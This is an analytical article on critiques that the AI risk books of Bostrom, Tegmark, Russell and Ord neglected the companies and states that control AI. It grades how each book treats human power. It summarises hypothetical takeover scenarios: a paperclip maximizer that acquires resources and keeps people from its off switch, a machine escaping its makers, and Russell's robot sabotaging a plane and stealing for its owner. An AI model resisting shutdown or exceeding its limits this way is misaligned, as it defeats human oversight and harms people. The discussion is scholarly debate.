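# Critiques that the AI risk books of 2014–2020 neglected human power holders

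## The books, their critics and the five charges

Between 2014 and 2020, two philosophers, a physicist and a computer scientist each wrote a book warning that machines could outthink people and escape their control. The books reached a wide public, and some of the richest people in technology repeated the warning. Other technologists, along with novelists and scholars of the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI), replied that the warning left out power holders, meaning the people, companies and states that decide how to build AI and whom to use it on. These critics made at least five different complaints, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

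### The four books

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) follows the subtitle and divides the book's argument into three parts: how machines far more capable than people might come about, why the default result would be catastrophe, and what might prevent it. The second part rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not care about anything that people care about. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in existence, keeping their final goals intact, becoming more intelligent and acquiring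 resources. The publisher's description compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

Bostrom wrote in an academic style for an academic press. The New Yorker's profile of him, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, credits him less with new ideas than with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a "messy corpus" of old ones. Wilson (2017) reviewed the book and advised casual readers to try a few reviews instead. The book still reached the New York Times list of best-selling science books, and much of its influence probably came second-hand.

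Max Tegmark followed in August 2017 with *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. His title comes from a history of life in three stages. Bacteria (Life 1.0) evolve their bodies and behaviour. People (Life 2.0) can also learn, and so rewrite their "software". Life 3.0 could redesign its hardware as well, and Tegmark thinks that AI may bring it about. He thinks the outcome could be anything from flourishing to extinction, and he worries less about a malicious machine than about a very competent one with the wrong goals. The book opens with a fictional story and describes about a dozen imagined futures, and Tegmark wants general readers to say which they would choose.

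Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* in October 2019. In it he criticizes his own field for judging machines by how well they achieve a fixed objective that people have written down. He argues that people cannot write down everything they care about, and that the omissions do more damage as machines become more capable. He proposes instead a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. Russell writes for the general reader, though the people he most needs to convince are other AI researchers.

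*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* (March 2020) is by Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher and a colleague of Bostrom's. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. AI fills only part of one chapter, and the book also covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics. Ord nevertheless gives AI the highest probability of any single risk. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one from AI with the wrong goals at about one in ten. He too wrote for general readers, and hoped to persuade them that protecting the future is an urgent moral task.

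### The basic terms and the paperclip maximizer

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. A chess program that beats every living player does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

The standard illustration of the danger is the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom made famous and several of his critics have borrowed. In it, a factory owner gives a very capable AI system the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system can improve itself in pursuit of its goal but cannot change the goal, as the novelist Charles Stross explains in his talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* (2017). It makes itself more intelligent and acquires more metal and electricity, because all of these help it make more paperclips. It also keeps people away from its off switch, because it could make no paperclips if someone switched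 it off. Eventually it starts turning the metals of the solar system into paperclips, which ruins the people who gave it the goal, although it bears them no ill will. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) recounts a similar example from Elon Musk, in which a machine that picks strawberries ends up covering the surface of the Earth with strawberry fields.

The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers or humanity want. The factory owner might limit what the system can do, for instance by keeping it off the internet, or might try to shape its goals. Alignment, which belongs to the second approach, means making an AI system's goals and conduct match human intentions or values. Earlier writers spoke of "friendly" AI. A system that follows an instruction literally can defeat the instruction's purpose. Brundage quotes an example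 from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, in which a machine told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

The definition of alignment does not specify whose intentions count. If the paperclip system does exactly what the factory owner wants, the owner has solved the control problem, but the neighbours may still have good reason to be afraid.

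Bostrom also uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, and "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could be a machine, a dictator or a democratic world government. The paperclip system would have a decisive strategic advantage if it improved itself so fast that within weeks no army, company or rival program could resist it. If it then used that advantage to rule, the result would be a singleton. Neither definition requires a disobedient machine. A state with an obedient superintelligence could hold the same advantage over everyone else.

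In his fifth chapter, as Brundage summarises it, Bostrom argues that a single AI project might advance enough to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were. Brundage cites several doubters, including the economist Robin Hanson, who finds it implausible that one project could outrun the rest of the world. Hanson regards intelligence as a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it. If he is right, a paperclip-making AI would always have competitors, and a takeover by a single machine becomes much harder to imagine.

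### The five charges

The concealment argument is that treating AI as an independent being hides the people who own it and profit from it. On this view, focusing on the goals of a paperclip-making machine draws attention away from the factory's owner.

According to the distraction argument, concern about superintelligence draws attention away from present abuses of power, so newspapers fill with stories about a hypothetical runaway system while nobody looks at the software that owners already use to hire and fire staff.

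According to the corporation argument, companies already behave like the dangerous, single-minded machine described in the books. The company in the paperclip example, for instance, put sales before everything else long before it had a computer.

Critics who make the standpoint argument say that a narrow, privileged group described the danger and defined it by what threatens that group. For example, a factory owner who has never had a boss may well dread taking orders from a machine, but taking orders is nothing new to his workers.

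The concentration argument is an objection to one response to the danger. If only a few approved companies or governments may build and supervise the most capable systems, control of AI ends up in few hands.

Stross shows why the charges need separate treatment. Early in his talk he dismisses the singularity, the idea that self-improving machines will soon surpass people, as a religion in disguise, and says he sees little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI will arrive any time soon. Minutes later he describes corporations as very old and very slow AIs. These positions are consistent because the comparison rests on what companies do now and doesn't depend on a forecast about machines. A critic could even hold that superintelligence is impossible and still press the concealment, distraction, corporation and standpoint arguments.

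The concentration argument depends much more than the other complaints on whether superintelligence is possible. If it is impossible, a handful of licensed companies would have a monopoly, a familiar problem with known remedies. If it is possible, those companies might gain a decisive strategic advantage that no regulator could take back. People who accept the books' central premise therefore have the most reason to worry about concentration. The other complaints would largely stand even if superintelligence were shown to be possible, although anyone who still called it a distraction would have to weigh present abuses against a real future danger.

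### The critiques in order of date

The earliest of the main critiques came about four months after Bostrom's book. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, had read news reports of warnings by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and he talked about them for an hour with John Brockman, the editor of the online discussion site Edge. Lanier (2014) names Musk and Hawking in *The Myth Of AI*, but Brockman brought in Bostrom's book, in his introduction to the transcript. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies alignment, accordingly described the conversation as framed in part around points from the book. Edge lists Russell among the participants in the discussion, which took place five years before he published his own book.

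Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote the op-ed *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* for the New York Times in June 2016. She opens by naming Bostrom alongside Musk as a prominent source of warnings and calling the worry a distraction. She also makes the standpoint argument, in a passage that Boing Boing reprinted.

That October Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence* (2016), which had the same title as Bostrom's book. He published it on his site, Idle Words. He reconstructs Bostrom's case as six premises and raises eleven objections to it, most of them about whether intelligence works the way the case requires. He then turns to how believing the case affects the technology industry, and reaches the question of who holds power over AI only near the end.

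The other two critiques appeared nine days apart in December 2017, and both compare the machine people fear to a company. Ted Chiang, a science fiction author and freelance technical writer, published his essay in BuzzFeed. Stross spoke at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. Boing Boing (2017) linked the two within days, in a report whose writer expressed the same view.

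| Date | Critic and occupation | Form | Book or people named | Main charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2014 | Lanier, computer scientist and musician | Recorded talk | Musk and Hawking; Bostrom's book in the editor's introduction only | Concealment, distraction |
| 25 June 2016 | Crawford, researcher at Microsoft | Op-ed | Bostrom and Musk | Distraction, standpoint |
| 29 October 2016 | Cegłowski, web developer | Talk | Bostrom and *Superintelligence* | Distraction |
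| 18 December 2017 | Chiang, science fiction writer | Essay | Musk, Gates and Zuckerberg; none of the four books or their authors | Corporation |
| 27 December 2017 | Stross, science fiction novelist | Talk | Musk and the futurist Ray Kurzweil | Corporation |

No critic in the table makes the concentration argument their main charge. Cegłowski comes closest when he complains that people use the prospect of a machine takeover to justify clever people trying to take over the world first.

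Cegłowski is also the critic who directly attacks one of the books, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Crawford attacks Bostrom as one voice among several, and Lanier, Chiang and Stross attack the public alarm. The alarm and the book are connected. Brundage records that Musk and Bill Gates recommended *Superintelligence*, and that Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, of which $1.5 million was meant for a centre directed by Bostrom. But Musk's strawberry story is much shorter than Bostrom's argument, and an objection that defeats the story may not defeat the argument. Brundage complained in 2015 about op-eds that tried to debunk Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do. Bostrom had granted that superintelligence might be decades away, but claimed that making it safe is hard enough to justify starting early.

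All five critiques came before *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, and only Chiang's and Stross's came after *Life 3.0*. The critics cannot have been responding to Russell's or Ord's book, so anyone who applies the charges to those two books has to check whether they fit.

Three of the critics returned to the subject after 2020, when all four books were in print. In March 2021, Chiang published an essay in the New Yorker against the idea that computers will make themselves smarter, and gave an interview to Ezra Klein of the New York Times, according to Locus' *Blinks* (2021). Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes him in the interview tracing most fears of technology to fears of what capitalism will do with it. Crawford expanded her case into a book, *Atlas of AI* (2021), which Jansen and Pooley reviewed in *Neither Artificial nor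 Intelligent*. Stross spoke in Stuttgart in November 2023 on the harm done by taking old science fiction as a guide to the future, according to the blog post *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023). The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that month, and by then his targets included governments that had taken up the warning about AI risk.

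## What the books say about people who hold power over AI

Lanier, Chiang and Stross could complain about the public alarm over AI without reading any of the four books. Their complaint is harder to make against the books themselves, because Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and Ord all write about people who might misuse AI. A fair critic therefore has to argue that the books give human power too little attention, not that they leave it out, and has to explain how much would have been enough.

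### Four grades of neglect

A book can treat human power in four ways, which an imagined book about the paperclip factory illustrates. Human power is absent if the book never mentions the factory's owner. It is mentioned if the book notes the owner's greed but makes an argument that would be the same if he weren't greedy. It is argued but not answered if the book spends a chapter arguing that a greedy man with an obedient machine endangers his neighbours, then makes recommendations only about the machine. It is treated in full if the book makes that argument and also recommends something about the owner.

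These grades (absent, mentioned, argued, treated in full) work better for individual subjects than for whole books. An author may examine closely who will control a future superintelligence but barely consider the companies and governments that now use ordinary AI on their workers and citizens. Most of the critics were complaining about the companies and governments of their own day, so a high grade for coverage of future power holders won't satisfy them.

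### Bostrom on projects and their masters

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers who would control the first project to achieve superintelligence. He separates the people who build the system from the people who decide whether, how and when to build it. His example is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. Its scientists answered to the American military, the military to the government, and the government to the country's voters, who made up about a tenth of the world's adults.

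Bostrom expects states to take charge of superintelligence. A government that thought a project on its territory was close to success would probably nationalise it. A powerful state might get hold of a foreign project through theft, bribery, kidnapping or conquest, and might destroy one it couldn't get. Bostrom also describes how intelligence agencies could track AI researchers through their papers, forum posts and degrees. He discusses whether this is feasible, but not what else a government might do with a list of these researchers.

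Bostrom gives companies a small part. Industry groups might lobby to protect a profitable business from criticism, but a company that came near to superintelligence would probably end up working for a government. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano took a similar view. He thought it much likelier that somebody would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would steal the world's resources and get away with it. Because both men assume that a government would prevail over a company, readers who worry chiefly about companies will find little in the chapter to argue with.

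Bostrom next asks whether a human group with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to rule. The United States may have had such an advantage after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and it did not conquer the world. He lists several reasons for restraint. People and states rarely stake everything on a chance of getting more, since each extra million or province matters less to them than the last. They often follow rules or play a role instead of maximising anything. They can't be sure how a seizure of power will turn out, and conquest kills people as well as costing money. Conspirators must also fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five to the remaining fifteen. Each of the hundred therefore has a reason to leave the rules alone.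 KatjaGrace made the related point that the United States might have dominated the world with the bomb, but any small group of Americans would have found that hard.

None of these restraints need hold back a superintelligence that acts on its own account, a contrast Bostrom draws through much of the passage. The critics' worry is closer to the case where a few people command a superintelligence that obeys them. This case comes up when Bostrom imagines a nation so far ahead that it could disarm every other nation at the press of a button, with nobody hurt. With an even greater lead, it might persuade foreign populations to disarm with a very effective propaganda campaign. Taking over would then be far more tempting. He adds that if the leaders meant to benefit everybody, for instance by creating a fair and representative world government, it is "not clear" that anyone would have a cogent moral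 objection. A critic could reply that would-be rulers usually claim to mean well, and that other people need some way to check whether they do.

The emphasis changes in chapter 6. Bostrom grants that a project in control of the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. But he places "the more immediate locus of the power" in the machine itself, which might assert itself against its makers, and he calls this a point of paramount importance. He then describes how a machine could take over by itself, and later spends about 75 pages on controlling machines and choosing their goals. Chapter 6 lists drones, electronic payments and automated information filters among the things that might help a future AI control the world, without discussing what their present owners do with them. These chapters at most mention the companies and governments of 2014.

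Bostrom returns to human power in chapter 14. *Superintelligence 28*, a later guide from the same reading group, summarises his reasoning. Teams racing to be first may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration should make development safer and slower, reduce the damage from conflict and spread the benefits more fairly. Bostrom would like it to begin early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, although few people will see the need then. For now, he suggests that people promote his common good principle, that superintelligence should exist only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

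The principle is a recommendation about power holders, so Bostrom does more than make an argument about future ones. His treatment of them is still incomplete, because promoting a principle does not oblige anyone to follow it.

### Russell on misuse

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) is much more interested in what people already do with AI. His fourth chapter, "Misuses of AI", begins with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. By some estimates, more than a quarter of working-age adults informed for it, and its paper files came to about twenty billion pages. The Stasi struggled to process so much material, but software can increasingly follow what people say and do in speech, text and video. A regime that uses such software for control can in effect give each citizen a personal Stasi officer, on duty day and night. In freer countries, Russell adds, corporations collect and sell records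 of people's purchases, calls, health and movements.

After surveillance, Russell discusses how AI can be used to influence people's behavior. Software can blackmail people automatically, or tailor messages to each reader and learn from the reader's responses which ones work. A government can also score its citizens and reward or punish them accordingly. Russell objects that constant monitoring makes people miserable even if society looks harmonious, and that an act is no longer kind if it is done for points. He adds that people learn to improve their scores instead of their conduct, much as universities have learned to improve their rankings, and that a single measure of virtue overlooks the many ways people contribute to a successful society.

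Russell writes that the United States, China, Russia and, to some extent, Israel and the United Kingdom are in a dangerous competition to develop autonomous weapons, which choose and kill their targets without human intervention. His main objection is that such weapons are scalable. An attacker who wants to kill a million times more people can buy a million times more weapons, without needing anyone to supervise them, and could use them to wipe out an ethnic group while leaving property intact.

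Russell's recommendations vary by misuse. To counter false information, he proposes a right to "mental security", a right to live in a largely true information environment, and suggests professional standards for fact-checkers and penalties for forging recordings of real people. On weapons, he gives governments a reason to reject them and reports on treaty talks in Geneva. He objects to surveillance and scoring, but in that passage he proposes nothing that would stop a government from doing either.

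Russell says more about companies in the last chapter. He lists Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba as leading players in 2019, and observes that firms expecting to profit from AI may not share the public's interest in avoiding mass unemployment. He complains that a software company can release a product that affects billions of people without any outside oversight. He thinks software should eventually have to conform to approved design templates before anyone may sell it or connect it to the internet. He admits that a rule requiring AI to be "safe and controllable" would have no force yet, because nobody has defined those words precisely.

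Russell also admits that regulation won't stop everyone. He spends a little over a page on criminals, terrorists, rogue nations and a cartoon villain called Dr. Evil, who would all have an incentive to get round any limits on the design of intelligent machines. As a first step, he recommends an international campaign against cybercrime. But he worries less about these people succeeding than about them losing control of badly designed machines. Bostrom similarly shifts his focus from the people to the machine.

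An early passage of *Human Compatible* emphasises algorithms over the people who control them. Russell explains that the algorithms that choose social media posts aim to maximise clicks, and that they do so by changing users into more predictable people. He blames these algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things, and adds jokingly that people gave the software "a helping hand". Those people include the managers who wanted the clicks. The critics' complaint would seem well founded to someone who had read only this passage, but exaggerated to someone who had read chapters 4 and 10.

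### Tegmark and Ord

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* opens with a story in which a team inside a company secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. The team uses it to make money, first through online piecework and then through media and technology businesses. The team then gains political influence and eventually runs the world. Prometheus does what its owners want throughout the story. Tegmark waits until a later chapter to consider how a would-be dictator might use such a machine and how the machine might break free.

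People also rule in some of the dozen or so futures that Tegmark describes. In "enslaved god", they confine a superintelligence and make it work for them, and the results depend on what sort of people they are. In "1984", named after Orwell's novel, a human surveillance state prevents anyone from building a superintelligence. Tegmark ends the book with the Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference he helped to organise. One of them opposes an arms race in autonomous weapons. Another is close to Bostrom's common good principle and adds that superintelligence should not serve just one state or organisation. Tegmark therefore covers future power holders at least as well as Bostrom does, and he discusses them prominently.

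In *The Precipice*, Ord treats human rulers as a risk in their own right. He counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and collapse. He distinguishes between dystopias that nobody wants, those that most people want, and those that a small group enforces on everyone else. A totalitarian regime that could never be overthrown would be the enforced kind, whether or not AI made it permanent.

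Ord's pages on AI mostly concern machines with the wrong goals. He acknowledges serious worries about AI entrenching discrimination, causing unemployment, supporting oppressive surveillance and breaking the norms of war, but sets them aside because his book is about risks to humanity's whole future. This is the clearest example in the four books of a deliberate decision not to pursue present abuses. It would be odd to call it an oversight, though a critic may still object to the choice of subject.

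| Book | Where human power appears | Rough space | What the author recommends about it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Ch. 5 (state control, seizing power); ch. 14 (races, collaboration) | About 17 of 260 pages | Early collaboration; the common good principle | Future holders: between argued and treated in full. Present holders: mentioned |
| *Life 3.0* | Opening tale; dictatorship; futures under human rule; weapons | The whole opening tale, then scattered passages | No arms race in autonomous weapons; superintelligence for everyone's benefit | Future holders: at least argued, with a principle like Bostrom's. Weapons: treated in full |
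| *Human Compatible* | Ch. 4 (surveillance, persuasion, weapons); ch. 9 (selfish owners); ch. 10 (companies, malicious users) | About 18 of 256 pages, leaving out those on jobs | Standards for software and fact-checkers; machines that consider other people; action on cybercrime | Companies: treated in full. State surveillance: argued |
| *The Precipice* | Ch. 5 (enforced dystopia; a short list of present abuses) | A few pages | Avoid irreversible choices; reflect at length before settling the future | Future rulers: at least argued. Present abuses of AI: mentioned |

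Page counts are a poor guide to how the books treat human power. Bostrom and Russell give it about the same number of pages, but Bostrom writes about people who do not exist yet, while Russell writes mostly about organisations that his readers deal with every day.

### When the remedy for a human abuse is technical

One of Russell's examples is hard to judge. In his ninth chapter, Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, that cares only about the preferences of its owner, Harriet. She has forgotten her wedding anniversary, and dinner with her husband conflicts with a meeting with the secretary-general. Robbie delays the secretary-general's plane by causing a malfunction. If Harriet cares nothing for other people, Robbie may also steal from their bank accounts on her behalf.

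Russell thinks that making Harriet liable for everything Robbie does, as many American states make owners liable for their dogs, would merely teach Robbie to avoid detection. It also wouldn't prevent many nasty but legal acts, such as ignoring a stranger's heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt. Legislators could spend every day closing loopholes while Robbie found new ones. If Harriet enjoyed other people's suffering, Robbie would look for ways to cause it.

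Russell proposes building Robbie differently, so that the robot takes everybody's preferences into account. He draws on the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that an impersonal agent should give equal weight to each person's preferences while ignoring any wish to make others worse off. This is a technical remedy for an abuse of power, and a critic might say it neglects Harriet because it changes only the robot.

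That criticism doesn't succeed as it stands, because a technical remedy can address human wrongdoing, as locks do. A book neglects an abuse if it describes the abuse at length but proposes a remedy that wouldn't prevent it. A Robbie who refuses to delay planes would prevent Harriet's abuse. By that standard Russell treats the selfish owner in full, even if he still needs some way to make her accept such a robot.

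The standard works less well for wrongs that lie in ownership itself. In discussing jobs, Russell explains that automation generally raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital and lowers the share that goes to labour. When robots paint houses, the robots' owners gain and the former house painters lose. Even if Robbie weighed everyone's preferences perfectly while painting, Harriet would still collect the money. The new Robbie answers critics who object only to harmful uses of AI, but those who object to a few people owning the machines will think that Russell has left the main problem unsolved.

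### What the reviewers noticed

Among early readers of *Superintelligence*, Brundage came closest to the critics' concern. In comments that *Superintelligence 28* reproduces, he pointed out that arms races are common in a capitalist economy and that one was already under way in AI. Firms competing for customers, states seeking security, or both could drive the race. He doubted that Bostrom's simple model of a race matched the real one and wanted more research on how AI development, national security and markets affect one another. He also allowed that market pressure might help if customers rewarded the more ethical companies.

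Some members of the reading group were blunter. One thought that a human group using superintelligence to dominate everyone else was a more certain danger than a machine acting by itself, and listed dictators as evidence. Another expected everybody to endorse the common good principle until somebody gained a lead. Both comments appear in the discussion under *Superintelligence 28*, so some of Bostrom's sympathetic readers were saying by 2015 that he should worry more about people, before Crawford or Cegłowski had published their complaints.

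In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. If he is right, a superintelligence threatens its makers less, and they also have less to gain by turning it on everyone else.

*Human Compatible* came out after all five of the main critiques, so its reviewers could have raised the matter. John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth, did so most directly. In a review also titled *Human Compatible*, Gilbey (2019) described huge private investment in a largely unregulated field that might change human existence in ways the general population can do little about. He meant this as background, not as a criticism of the book. He credited Russell with a well-argued middle ground and agreed that autonomous weapons and mass surveillance need wider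 public debate.

Steven Poole (2019) reviewed Russell's book for the Spectator in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?* He recalled the recent news that companies had secretly hired thousands of people to check recordings of conversations with digital assistants, and wrote that much of what passes for AI depends on invisible labour in a "digital sweatshop". The rest of his review was mostly about the paperclip problem. He praised Russell's idea of a right to mental security but gave only half a sentence to people with "evil preferences", and he did not discuss what the book says about an automated Stasi or weapons.

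Kanta Dihal, who led a Cambridge project on the stories people tell about AI, was the only one of the three to complain about it. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, published in Physics Today, Dihal (2020) argued that too many people were writing about superintelligence instead of more pressing problems such as algorithmic injustice, but she called Russell's treatment of current ethical issues commendable. She objected to how the whole field divided its attention, and she did not name a company or government that gained from it.

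Dihal also dismissed *Life 3.0* in one sentence, as a book mostly about the ways in which a superintelligence "might be horrible to us". That leaves out the Omega team, the company employees in Tegmark's opening story who take over the world with a machine that obeys them.

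## The argument that belief in independent machines hides their owners

Readers of Tegmark's opening story always know who owns the machine. In *The Myth of AI*, a talk Edge published in November 2014, Lanier complains that people who use real AI services, by contrast, seldom think about the owners or the many others whose work keeps the services running. He blames a belief, long popular among rich and influential technologists, that programs are turning into creatures that will one day surpass people and take over. He thinks those who welcome such creatures and those who dread them make the same mistake.

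He wants research on the techniques to continue, and he was chief scientist of the company that Google bought to get into face recognition. But he calls the story about a new form of life fake. He even suspects that AI would be less of a threat if it really existed.

### From the translator to the owner of the computers

Lanier's main example is automatic translation. For about three decades, researchers looked for a compact program that could translate with the help of two dictionaries, but never found one. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere instead gathered a huge collection of documents that people had already translated, and wrote software that matched new text against it phrase by phrase. The results were clumsy but readable, and Lanier calls them a benefit to the world.

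This software keeps needing translators because news and slang change every day. Lanier says that companies collect fresh examples daily from millions of translators without their knowledge. Suppose a translator in Lisbon finds a good English translation for a new slang term. The software picks it up, and a week later it gives her translation to thousands of strangers, who credit the translation service. The company keeps whatever the service earns, while she receives nothing for their use of her work and may lose her next job to the service.

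Lanier distinguishes translators from the makers of buggy whips, whose product nobody needed once people had cars, because translation software would soon become outdated without translators. He also rejects the reply that free and cheap online services pay them in kind. A musician who lives from gig to gig earns nothing on a day when her child is ill. Savings, property and steady employment carry people through such days, and free online services can't replace them.

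Lanier compares the arrangement to a religion whose priests have people build pyramids for a god, when the work serves an elite. The new elite can tell translators that their work helps the AI. Lanier's argument is about the effects of this belief, whatever the believers intend, and he doesn't accuse the elite of bad faith. He says he likes most of the people who have done well out of the digital economy and is probably one of them.

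Software that seems intelligent can hide other things about a business. Lanier thinks Netflix's recommendations distract viewers from how few films it has to stream, though he regards this as harmless showmanship. He is more troubled by systems that learn from people they have already influenced. If a shop's software recommends a book to everybody and then records that the book is popular, nobody can tell whether the software has measured customers' taste or changed it.

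### The premises

Lanier spoke for an hour without notes or numbered steps, but the economic part of his case can go into five lines:

1. An AI service works only because many people supply it with examples.
2. When companies present the service as an independent being, the public credits the being and overlooks those people.
3. Because the public overlooks them, they go unpaid.
4. The money they would have earned goes to whoever owns the computers.
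5. Belief in independent machines therefore enriches the owners at the suppliers' expense.

The weak point is the claim that people go unpaid because the public overlooks them. Lanier himself says that musicians, photographers and investigative journalists suffered in a similar way before the translators did. Photographers lost income even though nobody believed that photo websites were alive. Cheap copying and weak bargaining power were probably enough to cause the loss, and a company that fully agreed with Lanier's talk could still refuse to pay for data.

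The belief more plausibly protects the arrangement than creates it. If the Lisbon translator asks for a share, the company can answer that the machine did the work, and people who think of the machine as a being will accept this more easily. This claim is weaker than Lanier's, but it is enough to support the concealment argument.

### Whether the danger is unreal

Lanier goes further and calls the fear that AI will destroy civilisation a massive misdirection. His economic argument can't support this, because people can profit from a belief whether or not it is true. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* compares people who study the danger from AI with engineers who study meltdowns at nuclear power stations. The owner of a power station may make a fortune and underpay the staff, but the engineers can't work out how likely a meltdown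 is from either fact.

Knowing who profits does give people a reason to distrust some of those who make claims about AI. If the owner of an AI company says his product has nearly godlike powers, listeners should ask for other evidence. This suspicion applies less to Bostrom, a philosopher who had no AI service to sell.

Lanier uses a separate thought experiment to argue that the fear is misdirected. Somebody invents a small assassination drone that anyone can make cheaply on a 3D printer. In one version, teenagers or terrorists print large numbers of them and kill people at random. In the other, a self-directed AI takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier says the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and that it hardly matters what controls it. He thinks society has to find a way to stop people from doing harm with such devices, and that technologists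 escape into fantasies about AI because they don't want to face this political problem.

MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) answers him in a note. By the same reasoning, humans would rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence, yet gorillas have stronger arms. Russell's later point that autonomous weapons are scalable also applies to the drones. Terrorists need more recruits to run a larger campaign, but software doesn't, so whether terrorists or software control the drones affects how many people die.

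Lanier is right that limits on killer drones would help in both versions. But he dismisses the second version because no algorithm was good enough to run such a campaign "for the time being". That is a forecast about what machines will be able to do, and its strength doesn't depend on whether translators are paid fairly.

### What Russell answered in 2014

Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words on Lanier's talk or the wider subject. Edge lists eighteen respondents, not including Bostrom. The comments that MIRI quotes are about whether machines will be dangerous, and none mentions translators or pay. The physicist Lee Smolin thought that the alarm rested on Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why a clever machine should want to depose anyone. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, said that AIs had not yet made a decision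 their creators regretted. MIRI cited as a counterexample the trading software that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than anyone could react. The writer Pamela McCorduck agreed with Bostrom that the perils were real.

MIRI's reply to Smolin does affect Lanier's complaint that the myth overpromises and so leads every few years to disappointment and ruined careers. According to MIRI, a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists gave a median estimate of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI. MIRI adds that Bostrom, the best-known author of the warning, put more of the probability on later years than they did, so at least in 2014 he was promising less than the experts.

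Russell's comment, "Of Myths and Moonshine", appeared after most of the others. He begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who demonstrated uranium fission in March 1939 and was convinced that the world was headed for grief. Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, a day after Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Russell grants that this proves nothing about AI. He thinks a convincing argument that disaster is more than a tiny possibility is enough to justify the warning, and that many contributors had attacked bad arguments while ignoring Bostrom's.

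His own argument starts from a machine that makes very good decisions, meaning decisions that score highly on an objective its human designer presumably specified. That objective may not match what humanity values. Any sufficiently capable system will also try to stay in existence and acquire resources, as in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

Russell adds that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. The paperclip factory's system might control output, cost, noise and the amount of waste in the river, with an objective that counts only output and cost. It would keep dumping more waste as long as doing so saved even a penny. Russell therefore wants researchers to build machines whose goals provably match human values.

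All of this addresses whether capable machines with badly specified aims would be dangerous. It also partly answers the thought experiment about drones, because Russell points out that a machine on the internet could reach billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure, so it would already have many ways to act on the world.

He does not answer the economic claim, and never says whether companies should pay for data or who collects the profits. He mentions the owners only as the source of commercial investment, which he cites as a sign of faster progress. The comment is short, so the omission doesn't show that he disagreed with Lanier. His mathematical point could even support Lanier, since a translator's income is a variable that a translation company might leave out of its software's objective.

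Russell returned to the sceptics in *Human Compatible*. His article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, drawn from one of the book's chapters, argues against people who dismiss the risk. There is no known reply by Bostrom, Tegmark or Ord to Lanier's claim about unpaid suppliers.

### Enchanted determinism

Lanier was mainly concerned with who gets the money. Six years later, Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford, whose 2016 op-ed had called the fear of superintelligence a distraction, made a related argument about who takes the blame. *Enchanted Determinism* (2020) examines how people talk about deep learning, a technique in which software builds up layers of patterns from very large numbers of examples. Experts and journalists often describe it as magical, because nobody can fully explain why it works so well. They also say it is accurate enough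 to reveal people's identities, emotions and character. Campolo and Crawford call this combination enchanted determinism. A company can cite the accuracy to justify using a system on people, and cite the mystery to claim it could not have known the system would harm them.

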